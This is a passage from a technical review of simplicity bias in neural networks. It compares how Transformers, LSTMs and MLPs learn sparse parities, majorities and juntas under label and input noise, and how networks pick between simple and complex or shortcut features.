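For the LSTM without attention, 49% of runs followed 2l + m when the example had 5 symbols, 92% followed l + 2m at 10 symbols, and 78% followed 3m at 20. The rule l + 2m is an odd candidate because it neither adds a constant to the input length nor triples it. Without it, every rule would have scored zero at length 10, and the 92% of runs that agreed with one another would have looked like noise. One of the remaining three rules would still have come out best by description length.

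Something similar may have happened at short lengths in the main tasks. With an example of 5 symbols in the adding task, 96% of LSTM runs without attention followed none of the three listed rules perfectly. They may have followed another rule, or different rules in different runs, and the two scores can't distinguish these cases. This is less of a problem in the image experiments because the outputs are pictures. Zhang and colleagues listed only the identity and the constant, but they could see that networks of intermediate depth were producing outlines.

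Kharitonov and Chaabouni also applied their measure to SCAN, a larger benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the version they used, which has 14,670 training examples, "jump" appears only by itself, while other verbs appear in many combinations. On 7,706 new commands containing "jump", the convolutional networks got between 14% and 36% exactly right, depending on the filter width. The LSTMs and the Transformer got almost none right. Yet composing had a shorter description length than memorising for every learner, including the Transformer (about 7,300 nats against 23,700). In the small composition task, memorising had the shorter description length for the Transformer at every number of "thrice" examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the many combinations with other verbs make composing the simpler explanation of the SCAN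 data.

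## Transformers, LSTMs and MLPs on sparse Boolean functions

In the sequence tasks, several short rules fitted the training data, and the experimenters recorded which one each network followed. Experiments on sparse Boolean functions usually provide enough labels that only one short rule fits them, and test whether a network finds that rule or fits the labels another way.

### Parities, majorities and juntas

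Take strings of six bits and suppose that only the second, fourth and fifth bits matter. In 011010, these bits are 1, 0 and 1. The experiments use functions of the following kinds:

- A *k-sparse parity* is 1 when the number of ones among k chosen bits is odd. The example has two ones among its three chosen bits, so its parity is 0.
- A *k-sparse majority* is 1 when more than half of the chosen bits are ones, so it is 1 for the example.
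- A *k-junta* is any function of k chosen bits. To draw one at random, an experimenter tosses a coin for each of the 2^k combinations of those bits and keeps the results as a table. The output for the example is whatever the coin gave for the combination 1, 0, 1.

Parities and majorities are therefore juntas, but very unusual ones. There are about 4.3 billion possible truth tables on five chosen bits, and only one is the parity of all five. That parity has a sensitivity of 5, while the majority has 1.875 and a random table averages 2.5.

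### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

The majority of five bits equals any one of those bits in 69% of all strings, whereas an irrelevant bit matches the label only half the time, so each relevant bit can be detected on its own. The parity of five bits equals any one of them, or the parity of any four of them, in exactly half of all strings. A network that uses only four of the five relevant bits therefore predicts parity no better than one that uses none, and gradient descent can't lower the loss by finding the bits one at a time.

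Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a result by Kearns (1998) that gradient-based methods need at least n^Ω(k) computational steps to find a parity of k bits among n. The exponent grows in proportion to k. For 4 bits among 40, n^k is 2.56 million, but the notation leaves out constants, so the bound doesn't predict how long a particular network will take.

The difficulty comes from the learning method, because other algorithms find parities easily. A parity is a linear equation in the bits modulo 2, and solving just over 40 such equations is enough to identify four positions out of 40. Errors in the data break this approach, and Peters and colleagues describe learning parity from noisy data as an intractable problem.

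Training on parity also produces the long flat stretches and sudden jumps described earlier. Paren recounts a finding by Barak and colleagues (2022) that useful signals in the weights grow gradually during the flat stretch, although the loss doesn't show it.

### Sensitivity before and during training

Bhattamishra and colleagues first compared Transformers and LSTMs with random weights, as earlier experiments had done with MLPs, mostly on 20-bit strings. For each network size, they sampled between 75 and 1,000 sets of weights and estimated sensitivity from 10,000 strings. They divided sensitivity by the number of bits, so a random Boolean function scores about 0.5.

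With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, much larger than people usually use to start training, most Transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still lower than random tables. Adding layers raised sensitivity in both, but even 12-layer Transformers were heavily skewed toward low values compared with one-layer recurrent networks. The difference was much smaller with Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that uses far smaller weights. Both architectures then had low sensitivity, and the Transformers' was somewhat lower.

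Random LSTMs also compute full parity far more often than chance would predict. Among ten million small LSTMs on five-bit strings, about 1 in 30,000 did so, whereas a random table of outputs would match parity less than once in two billion draws. None of ten million Transformers computed parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that random Transformers resemble *hard attention*, a simplified model in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Fixed-depth circuits can simulate hard attention, and these circuits compute only functions with low average sensitivity.

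In an experiment on fitting random labels, Transformers learned simpler functions than LSTMs. The experiment used 20 data sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings and 100 runs of each architecture. Since no rule generates random labels, the sensitivity of the final function reflects the learner's own bias.

The Transformers ended training with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs on bit strings, but not on text. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity on two collections of film reviews by replacing one word at a time with a random word and counting how often the predicted sentiment changed. It rose during training in both architectures, as it had on bit strings.

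### Sparse targets with some wrong labels

The next experiments used targets that the networks could learn. On the parity of 4 bits among 40, Transformers generalised well from 30,000 labelled strings, while LSTMs fitted every training label but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised easily over a range of settings, and Transformers had trouble fitting even the training data.

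Another task combined both parities in one data set of 30-bit strings. The first bit determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of four chosen bits. After training on 15,000 examples, each architecture had learned a different half of the task.

| | Training accuracy (%) | New strings, full parity (%) | New strings, sparse parity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | near 100 | 50 |
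| Transformer | about 75 | 50 | near 100 |

The Transformer's training accuracy is what we would expect if it classified half the training examples correctly and guessed on the rest. The LSTM reached its training accuracy by memorising the half on which it couldn't generalise.

Sensitivity alone cannot explain the LSTMs' results. Full parity on 40 bits has a sensitivity of 40 and sparse parity has 4, so LSTMs learned the more complex function by this measure but failed to learn the simpler one. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that a bias toward low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the Transformers' success on sparse parity. They also accept that the tasks may simply suit one architecture or the other.

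The Transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean strings from the sparse parity task even when between 5% and 20% of the training labels were flipped. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had not memorised the wrong ones, although some began to after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted all the training labels but stayed at chance on clean strings.

On ten random juntas, each depending on 5 of 50 bits, Transformers again generalised perfectly with 10% of the labels flipped. LSTMs fitted every training label, but their test accuracy stayed below 75%. On majorities of five bits, LSTMs generalised on shorter strings, but their accuracy also fell below 75% on longer ones.

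Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the LSTMs' failure on sparse parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues spent about 400 GPU-hours searching for working settings, and also tried adding positional encodings. Stronger regularisation only made the LSTMs fit the training data more slowly, and when increased further, stopped them from fitting it at all.

The contrast has limits. LSTMs also learned sparse parity on strings of up to 20 bits. Transformers overfitted in every run with 1,000 examples of the 40-bit task, though 2,500 could be enough. They also failed to generalise well when 5 of 100 bits were relevant. Neither architecture learned either kind of parity with SGD, so all the successes depended on Adam.

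The difference mostly disappeared when Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted a meaningless third symbol at random places in the string, which shifts the relevant bits to new positions without changing the label. Both architectures then generalised on short strings but not on long ones. Transformers did better only when the length barely varied. This suggests that their advantage on sparse functions depends on the relevant bits having fixed positions, which a Transformer's positional encodings can single out.

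### Noise on the input bits

Peters and colleagues added noise to the inputs but kept the labels correct. They drew a string, computed its label, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained the network only on these noisy strings, then tested it on clean ones to see whether it had learned the original function.

Parity suffers most from this kind of noise, because a single flip among the relevant bits changes the answer. The parity of k noisy bits matches the label only if an even number of them flipped, which has probability

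½(1 + (1 − 2p)^k).

If 10% of the bits flip at random, a parity of four bits matches the label 70% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority of five bits.

Peters and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for majorities of 5 bits among 20, 5 among 40 and 3 among 50. They trained 300 networks of each architecture at each noise rate. They set the starting weights at random and drew settings such as depth and learning rate at random from ranges where at least 70% of networks had learned the task without noise. At modest noise rates, the median Transformer was more accurate than the best of the 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on noisy strings.

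The parity of 4 bits among 20 was harder. With 5,000 examples, many Transformer and LSTM runs failed to learn it. The two architectures did about equally well without noise, but with noise the Transformers learned the function more often and the LSTMs practically never did.

The next experiment contradicts the suggestion from these results that Transformers are good at recovering a function from noisy inputs. Peters and colleagues trained Transformers on 3,200 random juntas, each depending on five to seven of ten input bits, with noise rates from 0 to 30%. The Transformers were nearly as accurate as possible on new noisy strings and barely overfitted, but they usually failed to reproduce the target on clean strings. Too little data cannot be the reason, since each network received 5,000 examples and there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits. The experiment did not include LSTMs, so it does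 not show whether they would do better.

### Why parity and odd majority are special

The best noisy predictor gives each noisy string its more probable label, and it can differ from the target. Suppose the target is 1 only when all three relevant bits are 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. When the noisy bits are 111, the chance that the clean bits were also 111 is 0.75³, or 42%, so the better answer is 0, as it is for every other combination. Always answering 0 is right for 87.5% of noisy strings, while applying the target rule to the noisy bits is right for only 85.5%. A learner that minimises its error on noisy strings should therefore always answer 0, which is wrong for every clean 111.

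For parity, the best guess is always the parity of the noisy bits, because an even number of flips is at least as probable as an odd number when p is below one half. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018) showed that majorities of an odd number of bits have the same property and called such functions *self-predicting*. Peters and colleagues point out that most functions are not self-predicting.

They also show that the best noisy predictor is usually simpler than the target. For a random function of n bits, where n is large, its average sensitivity is approximately

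(n/π) arccos[ 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ].

The target's sensitivity averages n/2, while the formula gives 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.30n at p = 0.25. The best noisy predictor is less sensitive because it takes a weighted vote among the target's values on nearby strings. Two strings that differ in one bit have similar neighbourhoods, so their votes tend to agree. In several million random functions of five to eight bits, Peters and colleagues found no case where the best noisy predictor was more sensitive than the target, although they constructed a rare exception by hand.

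Wrong labels don't have this effect. If labels flip with a fixed probability below one half, the true label of every string is still more probable than the wrong one, so any target function remains the best predictor of its own noisy labels. Transformers could therefore learn random juntas with 10% of the labels wrong and still fail on random juntas with noisy bits.

An experimenter who used only parities and odd majorities, which are standard targets in this field, would have concluded that Transformers are robust to noisy inputs. In-distribution tests on the juntas would have supported that conclusion, because the best noisy predictor scores highest on fresh noisy strings. Exposing the failure required an ordinary target, clean test strings and heavy noise. For juntas of this size, the target and the best noisy predictor were usually the same function when the noise rate was below about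 10%, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural data may not be noisy enough for the two to differ.

### The trap experiment

On random juntas, any learner that minimises its error on noisy strings will tend to miss the target, whether or not it has a simplicity bias. To separate the effect of minimising noisy error from that of a simplicity bias, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that was more sensitive than the best noisy predictor but almost as accurate on noisy strings. They chose a function that depends on 8 of the 14 bits and is 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of those 8 are ones, and they used a noise rate of 20%.

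| Ones among the eight relevant bits | Target | Best noisy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 |

The best noisy predictor is right on 62.4% of noisy strings and the target on 62.0%, so training on noisy data does little to steer a learner toward either one. But the target's sensitivity is 3.5, compared with about 2.6 for the best noisy predictor.

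With 10,000 training examples, Transformers moved toward the simpler function and failed to learn the target. LSTMs failed too, but by memorising the training data.

Peters and colleagues then added the term −λI[f̂] to the loss, where I[f̂] is an estimate of the network's sensitivity and λ sets the term's strength. The minus sign lowers the loss for more sensitive functions, though the abstract instead describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity. With λ = 1, Transformers escaped the trap, and most runs ended much closer to the target. This worked only for a narrow range of λ.

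The result makes simplicity bias a plausible cause of the failure but isn't decisive, because the added term would push any learner toward more sensitive functions, and the target was designed to be more sensitive than the trap. The trap was also slightly more accurate on noisy strings, so minimising the error favoured it a little.

The last comparison used an even number of relevant bits instead of an odd one. The target was the majority of 4 bits among 30, with a tie counted as 1. At a noise rate of 32%, the best noisy predictor outputs 0 only when all four bits are 0. Transformers failed to learn the majority from noisy strings, and the switch to an even number was enough to remove most of their lead over LSTMs. The added loss term barely helped, because the target is about two percentage points less accurate than the best noisy predictor here, compared with 0.4 points in the trap.

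### MLPs and Transformers on noisy parity

Paren compared Transformers with MLPs on parities where half of the bits are relevant. The *feature size* d is the total number of bits that could matter, so a feature of size 16 is the parity of 8 out of 16 bits. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16, and 705,432 ways to choose 11 from 22.

Paren flipped exactly one relevant bit in a fixed share of the examples, whereas *Trapped by simplicity* flipped bits independently. Flipping one relevant bit always changes the parity, so his noise has the same effect as wrong labels. The target is therefore always the best predictor, and the weakness that Transformers showed on random juntas can't appear.

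Without noise and with 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned features up to size 16 from 8,000 examples and up to size 22 from 80,000. The Transformer also learned size 16 from 8,000 examples, but did worse than the MLP with 80,000. At size 16, both networks generalised perfectly after training on about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, so both were biased towards learning the parity over memorising the examples.

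In the experiments with noise, Paren varied the share of examples with the correct parity from 60% to 100% and increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data. More data helped the MLP learn large features when there was little noise, but with heavy noise it often memorised the examples with the wrong parity. The Transformer tolerated noise better, and more data increased this advantage but did little to help it learn large features. So which architecture looked better depended on whether noise or feature size made the task hard.

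Paren reports several other differences between the two networks. At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. It also had dropout, a penalty on large weights, a limit on the size of each gradient and a learning rate of 0.0001. The MLP had no dropout or weight penalty, and its learning rate was 0.0003. He did not match the networks on parameters, computation per step, memory or running time, because matching one of these would leave the others unequal. Instead, he chose sizes at which each network succeeded only some of the time over a similar range of features. He therefore presents the results as differences between two architectures with these sizes and training settings, not as a ranking of the architectures.

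By that reasoning, trends within each architecture are more reliable than a comparison at any one setting, because the choice of network sizes partly determines where one network overtakes the other. The number of weights is unlikely to explain why the MLP handled larger features. When every example was new, an MLP with about 2,000 weights learned features up to size 18, while a Transformer with about 40,000 had trouble with size 8. Regularisation is a more serious concern for the results on noise. Dropout and weight penalties both discourage memorising, and only the Transformer had them, so their absence may explain the MLP's overfitting as much as its architecture does. Training an MLP with the same regularisation would test this.

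### Why more examples can lower accuracy

The Transformer's decline with more data is surprising, because extra examples contain more information about the parity. The table gives Paren's average training and test accuracies, in percent, for a noiseless feature of size 18. In the middle column, every network had 10,000 training steps. In the last column, the number of steps grew with the data, so each example appeared about 320 times.

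| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | 320 passes: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |
| 240,000 | not run | 100 / 100 |
| New examples at every step | 50.0 / 50.0 | not run |

With 10,000 steps, the Transformer memorised the smallest data set and failed to generalise. With 80,000 examples, it had not begun to fit the training data by the end of training. It did best with a data set between these sizes. The two schedules are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% indicates how much the averages vary between repetitions.

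Longer training removed the problem at this size. For size 22, when the training set grew from 24,000 to 240,000 examples, with ten times as many steps, training accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.1% but test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. Paren argues from the drop in training accuracy that the slowdown persists. The drop is weak evidence that the Transformer learned the rule more slowly from the larger set, because the higher training accuracy on the smaller set probably reflects memorising, which is easier with fewer examples.

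Paren suggests, but did not test, that attention finds the relevant bits from a gradient signal that weakens relative to the noise as the data become more varied. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, give a different explanation and test it by intervening on the training. In a small sample, accidental correlations between labels and combinations of bits make the output layer's weights grow quickly at the start. This growth increases the gradient for the first layer, which has to find the relevant bits.

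They prove a version of this for the parity of two out of d bits and a single hidden unit that computes ½(w·x)². The output weight starts very small, and its gradient depends on how strongly the labels correlate with pairs of bits. Over all possible strings, only the pair of relevant bits contributes, and the gradient is about 1/d. In a sample of N strings, every pair correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and together these correlations give a gradient of about 1/√N. With d = 100 and N = 400, the sample's gradient is about five times as large as the gradient over all strings.

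If accidental correlations cause the speed-up, it shouldn't require correct labels in the first phase. Liu and colleagues trained MLPs on a small set with random labels and then switched to the full data with true labels. These networks learned the parity much faster than those trained on the full data throughout. The random labels contained no information about the rule, so it is hard to attribute this result to repetition helping a network learn the rule.

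The speed-up also occurs without small random batches. When MLPs used the whole training set at every step to learn a parity of 6 bits among 20, they needed about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible strings.

These experiments show that the effect is not specific to Transformers, even though Paren's MLPs generally improved with more data. Differences in optimizer and network width could explain the different results. Liu and colleagues trained their MLPs with SGD, while Paren used Adam. Liu and colleagues also found that the effect shrinks as networks get wider, and Paren's standard MLP was five times as wide as the narrow ones where they saw the largest effect.

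Tuning can remove much of the gap between small and large data sets. In MLPs trained on parity, suitable starting scales for each layer closed it. In Transformers, Liu and colleagues started the weights that determine the attention scores at eight times their usual size, which greatly helped training on large data sets. They almost closed the gap by normalising the vectors that these weights produce, but this slowed learning on two other tasks, modular addition and linear regression from examples in the input.

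Starting with little data can achieve some of the same benefit without retuning the network. When a Transformer was trained on Paren with 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the best of three schedules used only a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of training.

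## Training data in which a simple and a complex feature both fit

Only one short rule fits a sparse parity task with enough labels, but several often fit natural data. Someone sorting photographs of white swans and bears could go by colour, which fails only for polar bears, or by shape, which is harder to describe but almost always right. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets with this kind of choice. Every input contains a simple feature and at least one complex feature, any of which is enough to predict the label. After training a network, they shuffled one feature across the examples to see whether the predictions got worse.

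### Slabs and joined images

The synthetic inputs have 50 coordinates, each carrying one feature. On a *linear* coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. On a *k-slab* coordinate, the classes alternate across k bands, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. The number of linear pieces in the boundary, one of the simplicity measures described earlier, is therefore one for a linear coordinate, four for a five-slab and six for a seven-slab.

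One data set has a linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. Another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates, so the five-slab coordinate is the simple feature. Comparing results on the two tests whether networks prefer straight boundaries in particular or whichever feature is simplest. A random rotation mixes all the coordinates, so no single input entry corresponds to a feature.

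The image data set has 50,000 training images, each with an MNIST digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. One class pairs the digit 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Counting linear pieces isn't practical for such images, so the digit is called the simple feature based on how much more easily networks learn it.

### The randomized score

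To find out whether a trained network f relies on a set of features S, Shah and colleagues replace those features in each test input with the same features from another input drawn at random. They keep the original label y. The *randomized accuracy* for S is

Pr[ f(x′_S, x_rest) = y ],

where x′_S is the borrowed part and x_rest is the unchanged part. If the network relies only on S, the score is 0.5, because the borrowed part comes from the right class half the time. If the network ignores S, the score equals its normal accuracy.

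These accuracies can't prove that a network ignores a feature. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two features, each equal to +1 or −1, with a weight of 2 on the simple feature and 1 on the complex one. The simple feature always determines the sign of the output, so accuracy is 0.5 when the simple feature is shuffled and 1.0 when the complex one is, just as if the network ignored the complex feature. But the size of the output depends on both features. With the simple feature shuffled, the positive example would get the higher output in three quarters of all pairs of one positive and one negative example. If the network ignored the complex feature, that share would be one half, with each tie counted as half a pair.

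It therefore helps that Shah and colleagues also report a score based on ranking, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). A perfect ranking scores 1.00, and a random one scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally common. They also compare the distribution of outputs before and after shuffling.

### Every architecture used the simple feature

The table gives the AUC for each type of network. The recurrent networks used GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler, and the image networks were four well-known convolutional designs.

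| Data | Network | Simple feature shuffled | Complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and five-slabs | MLP | 0.49–0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Convolutional | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Recurrent | 0.50–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab and seven-slabs | All three | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digits and photographs | Four convolutional designs | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the complex features also left the distribution of outputs essentially unchanged, so the networks had not merely given those features a smaller weight.

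The networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. The same kinds of network then reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic data with the same number of examples, and GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Increasing the number of complex features did not change the result. An MLP with 2,000 hidden units used one linear coordinate and none of the 249 complex features. For MLPs, the result was also the same with different optimisers and activation functions, with mild dropout, and with starting weights between a tenth and ten times their usual size.

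Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable. In 10% of examples, the linear coordinate fell in a narrow range that gave no information about the label, so the best possible accuracy from that coordinate was 95%. Each of the 49 seven-slab coordinates still predicted the label perfectly. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, the MLPs reached only about 95% accuracy on new inputs, and fell to chance when the linear coordinate was shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had memorised most of the roughly 2,000 examples, out of 40,000, that a classifier using only the linear coordinate would get wrong.

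Training first on the complex feature weakened the preference for the simple one. Shah and colleagues trained an MLP on seven-slab coordinates until it classified every input correctly, then replaced a coordinate it wasn't using with a linear one and continued training. The MLP kept using the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate. When they started the second stage from an equal mixture of the pretrained weights and random ones, the slabs lost much or all of their influence.

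They also prove a version of the result for an MLP with one hidden layer, whose inputs have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of noise. After a number of training steps that doesn't grow with d, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, described earlier, this one doesn't require the linear coordinate to have the widest gap between the classes. It covers only the first few steps, but by the end of them the network already classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, which leaves little error for it to learn from.

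### Why the architectures looked alike

The experiment shows that several architectures share the bias, but it can't show in which one it is strongest, because a score of 0.5 for the simple feature and 1.00 for the complex ones is the most extreme result possible. If one architecture learns a linear coordinate ten times as fast as a five-slab and another learns it a thousand times as fast, both may fit every label with the linear coordinate before they learn anything about the slabs. They would then get the same scores.

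The rotation probably made the architectures more alike too. Convolutional and recurrent networks are useful when neighbouring entries or the order of entries matter, but the rotation spreads every feature over all 50 entries. All four networks used on the image data were convolutional, and none of these comparisons included a Transformer.

On data made only of five-slab coordinates, which are equally simple, MLPs with different random starting weights learned different coordinates. Combining the predictions of ten such MLPs raised accuracy by about 20 points. On a version of the linear and seven-slab data with a noisier linear coordinate, combining ten MLPs did not improve accuracy, because they all relied on the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes.

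Comparing architectures requires tasks between these extremes, where one feature is only somewhat easier to learn than the other. To build them, an experimenter has to control each feature's difficulty independently of how well it predicts the label.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how often it agrees with the label. Its *availability* covers whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity justifies.

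Each input comes from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the more predictive *core* feature. The sign of each number indicates the class. If a number has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, its mean must be 1.28 on the correct side of zero for a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 for 85%. Each number is multiplied by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. Multiplying the shortcut by a larger constant makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label. Passing the shortcut through extra random layers of tanh units makes it less available, because the network has to undo them.

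The randomized score would be misleading here, because even an ideal classifier relies partly on the shortcut. When the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, and their values have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore test each network on an even grid of 900 combinations of the two feature values. They measure how much more closely the network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for the ideal classifier. The difference, called the *shortcut bias*, is zero for a network that uses both features ideally.

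When the two features were equally predictive, MLPs preferred the more available one. If that feature was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in ReLU and tanh networks than in linear ones. Specially designed activation functions can also change which feature a network prefers.

Hermann and colleagues derive a trade-off between the two properties for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel and several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and average, a bias that a linear network doesn't have. In the example above, the ReLU network would become more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's scale was about 1.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the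 two averages (1.28/1.04).

The same design works with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made the circle more available by enlarging it. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied too much on the larger circle even when its colour was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, reduced this excess reliance.

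Measuring a feature's availability in a trained network is harder than setting it in the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* sets availability independently of how well the feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead estimates availability from what a network learns. Its estimate rose when the shortcut predicted the label better, and it missed shortcuts that the network learned later than others. An experimenter who wants to explain a network's preference for a feature by its availability therefore needs to fix availability before training.

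A graded comparison would vary availability and predictivity in small steps and find where each architecture switches from one feature to the other. It would also need to check that every architecture can learn each feature alone, because otherwise an inability to learn the complex feature would look like a preference for the simple one. Equal changes to the data may not have equal effects on the networks. For example, enlarging an object may help one architecture much more than another. Paren uses noisy parities as a graded scale, in which the number of bits sets availability and the share of correct labels sets predictivity.

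### How the choice changes with more examples

The number of examples can also change which feature a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues explain this with the two-part code introduced earlier, under which more data can justify a more complicated rule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and gets 10% of labels wrong. Correcting its errors takes about 0.469 bits per example. An error-free rule takes 500 bits to state and no bits for corrections. Without any rule, each label takes one bit if both labels are equally common. The table gives the total number of bits in each case.

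| Examples | No rule | Shortcut | Error-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 958 | 500 |

Listing the labels gives the shortest description for up to 37 examples. The shortcut gives the shortest description from 38 to 1,023 examples, since 480 divided by 0.469 is just over 1,023, and the error-free rule does so for larger sets.

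If the number of bits needed to express a rule depends on the architecture, so does the number of examples at which a network switches from the shortcut to the error-free rule. Suppose a second architecture can express the error-free rule in 300 bits, with everything else unchanged. It would switch after 597 examples. If an experimenter trained both architectures on 800 examples, the first would use the shortcut and the second the error-free rule. The experimenter would see no such difference with 400 examples, where both would use the shortcut, or with 1,500, where both would use the error-free rule.

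Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits with a label that says whether the digit is at least 5. They could add two other features:

- **Colour:** the digit is red or green. In one group of images, red goes with the higher digits, and in the other group it goes with the lower ones.
- **Watermark:** the last column of pixels contains one of K random patterns for the image's group. A network that memorises the patterns can tell the groups apart and then use the colour to find the label.

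In one experiment, the digit always predicted the label, the colour predicted it 75% of the time, and there was no watermark. Networks used the colour when trained on few examples and the digit when trained on more. In the other experiment, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit, the two groups were the same size, and K was 50. Colour was useless without the watermark, but the two together predicted the label perfectly. As the number of examples increased, networks relied more on the digit at first, then less as they switched to the watermark. A network trained on less data could therefore be more reliable if the watermarks later disappeared or changed.

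To measure how many bits each rule takes to state, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only one feature was informative. They gradually increased the number of examples and added up how much the prediction loss exceeded that of a fully trained network. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. They then predicted the training-set size at which the two rules' total bit counts would cross, and compared it with the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other.

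Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Less reliable shortcuts led to earlier switches, and more watermark patterns led to later ones. The predicted switch is sudden, but the networks switched gradually and used some of both features in between. Marty and colleagues suggest this is because each of their candidate rules uses only one type of feature, whereas a network can combine them.

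The correlation is strong evidence that the trade-off determines when these networks switch. But the prediction uses learning curves from the same kind of network, so it doesn't explain why a given feature is easy for that network to learn. Marty and colleagues also tested only MLPs with two hidden layers, because the measurements require training many networks from scratch. Their theory applies to any architecture, so repeating the measurements with a convolutional network or a Transformer would show whether it predicts differences between architectures.

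The account fits the main result of the slab experiments. If the simple feature makes no errors, it takes fewer bits however many examples there are. The unreliable linear coordinate is harder to explain. It gives no information about 10% of the labels, which adds 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. A seven-slab rule needs about 50 numbers for a direction and six thresholds, or 560 bits at ten bits each. An ideal compressor with an ordinary code would therefore have switched to a slab, but the MLPs did not. The two results are compatible only if a seven-slab rule takes more than 4,000 bits to encode with these MLPs, which is possible because the measured description length depends on how easily they learn the rule.

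### What internal representations can hide

Shuffling a feature tests whether a network's answers depend on it. Some researchers instead look at the network's internal values to see which features it represents. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that this can give a false impression of which features matter.

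In one set of experiments, networks were trained to output several features at once, through separate outputs, so that they had to learn all of them. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer MLP received 32 bits and had to output one of them and the parity of four others. It learned both perfectly, but the single bit explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the parity did. The single bit's share kept growing long after the MLP had learned to output it, especially while the MLP was learning the parity.

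Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap, although the single bit still explained more. Another part arose because a network can compute parity in many ways, using different combinations of the four bits. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the parity first and also counted every pattern of its input bits.

Researchers often inspect a network by plotting its internal values along the two directions in which they vary most. In this MLP, such a plot showed two clusters that corresponded to the single bit and almost no trace of the parity. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the MLP's output was still perfect for the single bit but no better than chance for the parity. Predicting the parity better than chance required at least four directions. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that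 the MLP had not learned the parity, even though the full MLP computed it without error.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. On a standard similarity measure, two MLPs that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than to an MLP that computed only single bits.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the architecture. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and dominated the internal values of plain convolutional networks. ResNets, which add residual connections, also learned colour first, but shape dominated their internal values. When the networks instead had to report relations between three objects in an image, both types represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In MLPs, dropout combined with the Adam optimiser could slightly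 reverse the usual preference for easy features by the end of training.

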